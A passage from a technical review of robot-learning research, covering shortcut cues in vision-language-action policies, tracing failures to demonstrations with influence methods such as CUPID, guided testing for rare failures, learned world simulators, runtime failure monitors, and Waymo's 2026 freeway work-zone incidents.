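| π0.5 | 100 | 0 | 28 | 28 |

With ordinary training, the shortcut rate ranged from 0% to 100% on identical demonstrations, so nobody could have calculated it from the demonstrations alone. SmolVLA never took the shortcut but still failed in 90% of attempts.

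Task scrubbing changes the training method to make the visual cue harder to use. Training adjusts an extra classifier to identify the task from the policy's visual features, and adjusts the visual part of the policy to make that classifier less accurate. The visual signal therefore keeps changing while the instruction stays the same, so the policy learns to rely more on the instruction. The cue remains in the visual features, because a classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from them.

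The table may overstate how well task scrubbing would work in practice. The researchers chose the scrubbing strength for each model partly by testing on swapped pairings, which a developer may not have. One of the three π0.5 runs still took the shortcut about 90% of the time, and π0.5's average success under familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%.

The researchers also found a way to estimate a trained policy's reliance on the shortcut without moving a robot. They combine each training image with the other task's instruction and record the policy's internal representation of the action, h. Let a be the average representation for training recordings of the instructed task, and b the average for recordings from the viewpoint in the image. The action margin is

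(‖h − a‖ − ‖h − b‖) / ‖a − b‖

It is −1 if h matches the instructed task and +1 if h matches the task that usually goes with the viewpoint. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint gap, the average margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate. Someone still has to suspect the viewpoint and train the policy first, and the tests covered only one pair of tasks.

A model's behaviour with one cue does not reliably predict its behaviour with another. SmolVLA never took the shortcut in the simulated tests. On a real robot, the researchers trained it to place a green cup on the right and a purple cup on the left, and it still never took the shortcut when they swapped the pairings. But when the training recordings for one of the tasks also had a blue towel in the background, it took the shortcut in 27.5% of attempts under new pairings. Adding the towel raised SmolVLA-V1's rate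 from 17.5% to 100%. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so some of the difference could be due to the random seed.

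## Can a robot's failures be traced to its demonstrations?

Some demonstrations contribute more than others to a policy's failures, so a developer may want to know which ones to remove. Data attribution was designed for outcomes such as a classifier's loss. For a robot, the important outcome is task completion, which is much harder to connect to the training data.

An influence function needs the slope of the outcome with respect to the network's weights. A classifier's loss on a photograph is a known function of the weights, so a computer can work out its slope. Nobody has such a formula for a robot's success, because success depends on a long chain of actions and on friction, contact and other physics that the developer doesn't know exactly. The outcome of a single run is also either success or failure, which has no slope.

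### Influence on success

Agia and colleagues get round this with a standard result from reinforcement learning. Suppose that the policy π chooses each action a at random, with probabilities that depend on the observation s. The probability of a whole rollout τ is then

P(τ) = P(s₀) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The physics is in the factors P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), which don't depend on the policy's weights. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the physics then drops out of the slope:

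∇ log P(τ) = Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Let R(τ) be +1 if the rollout succeeds and −1 if it fails, and let J be the average of R over all the rollouts the policy might produce. The slope of J is

∇J = average over rollouts of R(τ) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

A developer can estimate this average by running the robot, without a model of the physics. The method built on it, CUPID, has five steps:

1. Train a policy on n demonstrations.
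2. Run the policy m times and score each rollout +1 or −1.
3. For each action in a rollout and each action in a demonstration, use an influence function to estimate how giving the demonstrated action more weight in training would change the log-probability of the rollout's action.
4. Add up these estimates for each pair of rollout τ and demonstration ξ, and divide by the number of steps T. Call the result G(τ, ξ).
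5. Multiply each G by the score of its rollout, and average over the rollouts.

In symbols, with ℓ for the training loss on a single action and H for the Hessian of the average training loss,

Ψ(ξ) = (1/m) Σ R(τ) G(τ, ξ)

G(τ, ξ) = −(1/T) Σ Σ ∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

where the double sum runs over the rollout's steps (s′, a′) and the demonstration's steps (s, a). The estimated change in J from removing the demonstration is −Ψ(ξ)/n.

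Here is an example with invented numbers for two rollouts and two demonstrations:

| | Score | G for demonstration A | G for demonstration B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout 1, success | +1 | 4 | 2 |
| Rollout 2, failure | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Ψ | | (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 | (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5 |

Demonstration B affected the robot's behaviour more than A did, but mainly by making the failure more likely. If the training set has 100 demonstrations, removing B should raise J by 1.5/100 = 0.015. Since J runs from −1 to 1, that is a rise of 0.75 percentage points in the success rate.

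### What CUPID improved

Agia and colleagues first tested CUPID on RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark with 300 demonstrations per task from people of varying skill. They scored the demonstrations using 100 rollouts, retrained Diffusion Policy on the ones they kept, and measured its success over 500 rollouts. CUPID matched or beat a method that selects diverse and predictable demonstrations, although that method kept demonstrations with better quality labels.

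The benefit depended on the task. About 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube, but removing almost any demonstrations lowered success at fitting a square nut onto a peg. On a harder task, in which two arms pass an object between them, the best result came from a variant that weights CUPID's score equally with a penalty for demonstrations with erratic influence. With fewer than 33% of the 300 demonstrations, this variant produced a policy that succeeded more often than the original Diffusion Policy.

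The tests on a real arm used 25 rollouts to score the demonstrations and 25 to evaluate each new policy. In one test, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations it slid the bin, and in the other 40 it first picked the bin up and repositioned it. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable and which the camera couldn't see. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed, so every rollout scored −1, and the demonstrations that had made the policy likely to slide the bin got the lowest scores. After curation, the policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. The variant with the penalty did badly because it treated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations as low-quality.

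Another test contained a deliberate shortcut. The arm had to pull a book out horizontally if it stood alone and vertically if another book lay on top.

| Background | Book alone, horizontal pull | Book on top, vertical pull |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 60 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations |
| Dark | none | 40 demonstrations |

With a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when a book was on top, and the book fell. It succeeded in 44% of attempts. After the researchers used CUPID's scores to remove half the demonstrations, it succeeded in 84%, a difference too large to be due to chance even with 25 attempts each.

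A rival method trained a classifier to distinguish states in failed rollouts from states in successful ones. It seems to have treated the stacked book as the cause of failure, since the failures happened when one was present. Removing demonstrations with stacked books would have strengthened the shortcut. CUPID avoids this mistake because it identifies the demonstrations that made the failed actions likely, which were horizontal pulls against a white background.

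Both tests traced failures that had already happened. The researchers had to run the robot with the altered bin before CUPID could find the demonstrations responsible. CUPID also gives each demonstration a number without describing what in it caused the failure. The researchers could name the white background as the cause because they had introduced the correlation themselves.

### Other ways to score demonstrations

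*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj et al., 2025) avoids rollouts by estimating how each piece of training data affects the policy's loss on a few demonstrations of the target task. For small policies, it fits a datamodel to the losses of 10,000 trained copies. For larger ones, it differentiates through training, as MAGIC does, but only through the last 100 of several thousand steps.

Held-out loss often predicts a robot's success poorly, so Dass and colleagues tested whether it was good enough for choosing training data. On four simulated tasks, policies trained on data chosen by loss did only slightly worse than policies trained on data chosen by success in rollouts. The pool mixed expert demonstrations with poor ones, so even a rough measure could help a lot. In real-robot datasets, the highest- and lowest-ranked examples usually looked alike and often came from the same robot, so a person would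 have had trouble telling from the images which would help.

In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) object to adding up influence over every moment of the target behaviour, because a moment of reaching is little help in judging whether a demonstration teaches a good grasp. They leave out the Hessian, scale every gradient to length 1, and score each training action by its highest similarity to any moment in a set of good demonstrations. Suppose one action has a similarity of 0.9 to one moment out of 100 and zero to the rest, while another has a similarity of 0.1 to all of them. Averaging gives 0.009 and 0.1, so it favours the second action, while taking the maximum favours the first. A demonstration's score is the average of its actions' scores.

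*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies CUPID's approach to π0, which has 3.3 billion weights, on 50 tasks at once. In a linear layer, the gradient for one example is the product of two much shorter lists of numbers, the layer's inputs and its error signals. ATHENA compresses the two lists before multiplying them, and keeps only the main directions in which the compressed gradients vary. This cut the computation from about 8,055 hours on one graphics processor to 26. To keep one task from crowding out the others, ATHENA ranks demonstrations once by their influence on their own task and once by their influence on the other tasks, then combines the two ranks. A single ranking of 720 demonstrations from six real tasks would have kept 115 of one task's 120 demonstrations and only 13 of another's.

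*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) chooses simulated demonstrations to add to a few real ones, and is designed to avoid choosing several that support the same rollouts. Suppose there are three successful rollouts. Demonstrations A and B each have an influence of 6 on the first rollout only, and C has an influence of 6 on the second only. CUPID gives all three demonstrations a score of 2. Once TUCO has chosen A, it ranks C above B, because C supports a rollout that A doesn't.

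| Method | What the score estimates | What it needs | Result on real robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DataMIL | Effect on loss in the target task | 5 to 40 target demonstrations | 61.0% success, against 40.0% for the best rival |
| Quality over Quantity | Similarity to the gradients of good behaviour | 10 to 20 good demonstrations, or scored rollouts | 86.7% success at grasping a banana, against 56.7% for the best rival |
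| ATHENA | Effect on success in a demonstration's own task and in others | Rollouts of every task | 68.0% success with two thirds of the data, against 60.0% with all of it |
| TUCO | Effect on the probability of each rollout | 10 successful rollouts per task | 85.8% success with half the simulated data, against 25.8% with all of it |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The banana result came from a dataset in which 40 of the 100 recorded attempts had failed, and finding failed attempts is easier than ranking successful ones. DataMIL's advantage was much smaller on ten simulated LIBERO tasks, where its success rate was 37.8% and the best rival's was 36.4%.

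The robot succeeded in 102 of 150 attempts with ATHENA and 90 with the full dataset, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It succeeded in 75 with a random two thirds of the data, and ATHENA's advantage over that is much less likely to be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues compared several methods on the same three real tasks, with 40 attempts per task. Each method chose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations to go with 10 real ones.

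| How the 600 were chosen | Inserting a peg | Stacking cubes | Cupcake task | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| DataMIL | 22.5% | 65.0% | 100% | 62.5% |
| CUPID | 75.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| TUCO | 82.5% | 75.0% | 100% | 85.8% |

Every row used the same amount of data, so the differences between rows came from the choice of demonstrations. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about success on a real robot.

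### Does better curation show that the predictions are right?

A score can be useful for choosing a dataset but unreliable for judging any one demonstration. Suppose the true effects of the demonstrations add up, the effects and scores both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is only 0.3. Keeping the half with the highest scores then gives 30% of the improvement that a perfect ranking would give. But if a developer picks two demonstrations at random, the one with the higher score is more helpful only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores still help in choosing a dataset because this small advantage adds up over hundreds of choices.

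Curation can also succeed when scores capture only a coarse difference between demonstrations. In the recycling bin test, any score that ranked picking up above sliding would have fixed the policy, even if it ranked the 80 sliding demonstrations arbitrarily. Agia and colleagues similarly explain that 25 to 100 rollouts are enough because CUPID only has to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, which takes fewer rollouts than estimating each demonstration's effect precisely.

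There are reasons to doubt the individual estimates. CUPID computes influence with TRAK, which was much less accurate than MAGIC for image classifiers, and it uses only one trained policy. The probability of an action is also hard to calculate with Diffusion Policy. Agia and colleagues first tried the training loss as a substitute, but the training examples it ranked as most influential rarely resembled the actions they were supposed to explain. They then used the average squared size of the network's output, which worked better but doesn't measure how likely an action is, so the final scores can't be read as changes in the success rate. Quality over Quantity scales every gradient to the same length, so by design its scores don't measure the size of an effect.

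The rankings also depend on the random seed. Lee and colleagues ranked 80 demonstrations with three seeds and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. Their method scored 0.77, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.66 between pairs of seeds. An older method that searches for similar observations and actions scored 0.33, which is what three random rankings would give on average.

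A direct test would remove chosen demonstrations, retrain the policy from several seeds, and compare the change in success with the predicted change. None of the experiments described here did this. All five research groups retrained policies, but they compared the success of policies trained on different curated datasets. Dass and colleagues came closest with the 10,000 policies behind DataMIL, but they used those policies to fit the scores and did not report how well the scores predict the loss after training on new subsets.

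Testing single demonstrations this way is hardly practical. At a success rate near 50%, a researcher would need about 36,000 rollouts of each policy for the rise of 0.75 percentage points in the example above to reach twice its standard error. Testing groups of demonstrations is more realistic. If the method predicts that removing a group will change success by 10 percentage points, about 200 rollouts of each policy would be enough, plus extra training runs to average out the effect of the random seed. Agia and colleagues trained 500 policies for their RoboMimic experiments, so such a test is feasible in simulation.

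Existing results suggest that such a test should vary the combination of demonstrations removed. On the square-nut task, CUPID's results suggested that nearly every demonstration was necessary, but Zhu and colleagues later used TUCO to remove half of them and got a better policy than with the full set. CUPID adds up the separate effects of individual demonstrations, so it can't represent demonstrations that are valuable only when similar ones are missing.

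The other is the model. Xu and colleagues used π0 to choose which 10% of the demonstrations to remove from 50 simulated tasks. Removing them raised π0's success rate under ordinary conditions from 43.4% to 44.7%, and that of π0.5, a later version, from 57.0% to 67.3%. Unless much of the difference between these gains is chance variation between training runs, a correct forecast of π0's gain would have been about nine percentage points too low for π0.5.

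## Which robot failures must still be found by trial?

CUPID can trace a failure to particular demonstrations only after the robot has failed. A policy that fails half the time produces about a dozen failures in 25 rollouts. If a policy fails once in 100,000 rollouts, a developer may never see it fail, and by the 3/n rule, confirming a rate that low takes 300,000 rollouts without a failure.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five versions of a simulated humanoid to stand, and the median version fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A developer who tested it 10,000 times would have had a 91% chance of seeing no falls. For a 95% chance of seeing a fall, the developer would have needed to run more episodes than the humanoid's training took.

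### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Agents fail much more often early in training. Uesato and colleagues recorded the starting conditions of each training episode, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed. The starting conditions were the humanoid's initial posture in one task and the shape of a simulated car's track in another. The researchers then trained another network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions.

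To find a failure, they drew many starts at random, ran the finished agent from the one that f rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they chose dangerous starts more often than chance would and then corrected for having done so:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of the run's start in ordinary conditions, and q is its probability in the test. They made q proportional to p√f, where f is the predicted chance of failure. If two starts are equally common and one has four times the predicted chance of failure, it gets twice as many runs. If f is exactly right, this choice minimizes the estimate's variance.

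Suppose 1% of starts are hard, and the agent fails from 1% of those and never from the rest. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary runs would produce one failure on average. A tester who picks hard starts for half of 10,000 runs would see about 50 failures. To correct for the extra hard starts, the tester weights each failure by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, which is again 1 in 10,000.

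The estimate is unbiased even if f is poor, as long as the test can select every start from which the agent might fail. But a poor f makes the estimate erratic. In the example, easy starts have a weight of 1.98, so one unexpected failure from an easy start would triple the estimate.

| Goal | Task | Random runs | Guided runs | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find one failure | Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
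| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of three | Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of three | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The savings are smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding a single failure, because the estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one.

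The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If the agent has a weakness that its weaker versions never showed, the failure predictor f won't direct tests toward it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst takes twice as many tests as random testing alone.

This does forecast failures from the training record, but only if training produces failures. Reinforcement learning produces them constantly. With behaviour cloning, a developer would first have to run weak versions of the policy to collect failures, which costs much less in a simulator than with a robot arm.

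### Forecasting a drop in success from edited images

*Predictive Red Teaming* gives an example of how hard it is to guess which changes will make a robot fail. A policy trained on more than 3,000 grasping demonstrations succeeded in about 65% of attempts. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut its success rate to about 10%, although the policy had seemed likely to tolerate this because the demonstrations showed objects in many positions. A person standing close to the table made little difference.

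The paper's method, RoboART, forecasts such drops in five steps:

1. Take the first camera images from held-out episodes, and have an image generator edit them to show a new condition, such as blue light.
2. Have a vision-language model discard edits that don't show the intended change.
3. Measure how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image is from those of the most similar training images.
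4. Flag the image if this distance exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the share of ordinary images above it equals the policy's ordinary failure rate.
5. Use the share of edited images flagged as the forecast failure rate.

The last two steps resemble the confidence threshold that Garg and colleagues used for classifiers, with distance in place of confidence.

The researchers checked the forecasts for two policies in twelve conditions, with at least 20 real trials of each combination. The forecast success rates were off by 10 percentage points on average for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between forecast and actual success were 0.8 and 0.7. With 20 trials, a measured success rate near 50% is itself off by about 9 points on average, so the first policy's forecasts were about as accurate as this test could show. The paper describes the second policy's 19-point error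 as roughly within the noise too, but it seems too large for that.

The forecasts also helped the researchers choose what data to collect. The researchers recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the first policy was forecast to do worst. Training it further on these demonstrations made it two to seven times as successful in those conditions.

However, someone still has to think of the conditions, and each one has to be visible to the camera. When Agia and colleagues shifted the weight inside a recycling bin, the camera images stayed the same, so RoboART would have predicted no change.

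*RoboFail* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2024) automates part of the choice of what to test. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second network to pick from 20 changes to a simulated scene, such as a red table, and rewards the network when the robot's policy fails. It then treats the network's probability of picking each change as the probability that the change causes a failure.

These numbers are only a ranking, because they add up to 1 across the changes. A policy that always fails under all 20 changes and a policy that fails 1% of the time under each could both get 5% for every change. With only 20 changes, a developer could measure the actual failure rates by simulating 100 runs under each, or 2,000 in total. A learned search makes more sense when there are too many combinations to try.

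### Rollouts in a learned simulator

A learned simulator can show, at least approximately, what happens once the robot moves, which an edited first image can't. The simulator is a neural network that takes the current camera images and the policy's next actions, and generates video of what the robot's cameras would record next. The policy responds to those images, and the cycle repeats.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) compared the Veo simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The simulator ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, although the success rates it predicted were too low. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects to pick up would reduce one policy's performance more than new backgrounds would, and that distracting toys would reduce it least.

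The simulator also revealed specific hazards. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop when told to, even though a pair of scissors was lying on it. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. The simulator correctly predicted these kinds of failure, but the paper presents them as examples, so they don't show how often the simulator's warnings are false.

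Simulators have since become good at ranking policies. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, ran eight policies through 4,186 simulated rollouts, and the scores correlated at 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-robot trials. When they edited the starting images to show places such as mine tunnels and spacecraft, the correlation with the same leaderboard was 0.970. Nobody ran the robots in those places, so the second figure shows only that the simulated ranking hardly changed.

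A high correlation across policies can also hide large errors on individual tasks. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark, the correlation between simulation results and real success rates over all tasks was 0.74. But one policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and never did so in simulation.

Other simulators are too optimistic. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier learned simulators often turned failed grasps into successes. Its own simulator cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulation, not a real robot. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports scores slightly above the real ones. The scores of Choromanski and colleagues were too low, so no single correction would fix both.

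Training the simulator on failures may help. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) does this and reports a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates across six policies. However, the simulator received each policy's actions in advance, so the test didn't measure how a policy would react to errors in the generated images.

An error of seven percentage points in the estimated success rate may not matter when choosing between policies that succeed 40% and 70% of the time, but it would hide a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs. For rare failures, a learned simulator is more useful for finding suspicious scenes to test on a real robot than for estimating a rate.

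### Warnings during a run

A robot can also avoid some damage by stopping when a run starts to go wrong. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained networks to predict a coming failure from a robot's recent camera images. A drone needed about half a second to stop, so the network had to predict a collision at least that far ahead.

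They also proved a bound on how often the warnings are wrong, counting both missed failures and false alarms. Their method first uses one set of environments to choose a probability distribution P₀ over possible warning networks. It then adjusts this to a new distribution P using N further environments. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error in new environments ≤ error in the N environments + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

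KL(P‖P₀) measures how far the adjustment moved the distribution. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 2.2 percentage points if KL is 0 and 5.5 points if KL is 50.

| Task | Policy's failure rate | Bound on wrong warnings | Wrong in simulation | Wrong on the real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone, scattered obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
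| Grasping mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Grasping mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Grasping mugs, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

In simulation, the bounds are impressively close to the error rates for a guarantee about neural networks. The warning networks caught all 11 real drone failures, but with so few failures, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 24%.

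The bound assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, so it doesn't cover a drone that meets a new kind of obstacle. It also gives little information about rare failures. For a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time, even the smallest possible value of the square-root term above, 2.2 percentage points, is 22 times the failure rate. Reducing that term to 0.1 points would take about 6.6 million environments. A network that never gave a warning would also be right 99.9% of the time, so Farid and colleagues derived separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms.

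Training the drone's warning networks took 20,000 simulated environments, including many in which the drone crashed. Sentinel, a monitor that Agia describes, checks for two kinds of failure and needs only successful runs and a description of the task.

The first is erratic behaviour. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions, carries out eight, and plans again. The last eight actions of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. They will disagree if the policy keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Sentinel samples many plans each time, measures how much their distribution has changed, and adds up the changes over the run. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

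The second is a lack of progress. A robot that stands still or smoothly puts an object in the wrong place has consistent plans, so the first check misses it. Sentinel therefore also gives a vision-language model a video of the run, the task and the time limit, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is failing. The model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow to prevent a collision.

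In simulated tests where most failures were of the second kind, the consistency check caught 44% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, the two checks together caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The researchers set the threshold for the chair task using only ten runs. Even a threshold at the highest of those ten scores would have given the consistency check about a 9% chance of a false alarm on a similar run.

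Agia also tested detectors that raise an alarm when the camera images look unfamiliar. When a policy had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, these detectors raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones. The consistency check raised an alarm in only 7% of the successful runs. RoboART may raise similar false alarms because it also treats unfamiliar images as likely failures, though it sets its threshold differently.

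Neither the warning networks nor Sentinel can forecast failures from training data, since both need observations from a run that has already begun.

### A low crash rate and a closed freeway

The driverless taxi company Waymo has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026).

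On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

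The low crash rate is compatible with the freeway failures because closed freeway lanes make up a tiny share of driving, and incidents without an injury don't count towards the injury rate. The three cars met the same closure, so together they are closer to one trial than to three independent ones.

Waymo had foreseen this kind of situation. Shortly before freeway rides began in November 2025, one of its engineering directors noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). From that remark, engineers could tell which situations to check, but not whether the cars would fail in them or how often.

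Waymo's robotaxi failures in freeway work zones came to light on the road. A recall filing in June described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The recall covered nearly 3,900 cars, whose software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The cars returned to freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). More incidents happened in November despite the corrections, so the company also learned on the road that its fixes were not enough.

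Public evidence does not show whether Waymo's training data would have revealed the problem. To find out, an investigator would need to know how many freeway closures the data contained, how crews had marked them, and whether a neural network, a map or a hand-written rule caused the cars to enter the closure. If the data contained hardly any closures like the one on November 5, someone could have spotted the gap before the cars drove on freeways. But if it contained thousands, counting them would have wrongly suggested that the cars could handle them.
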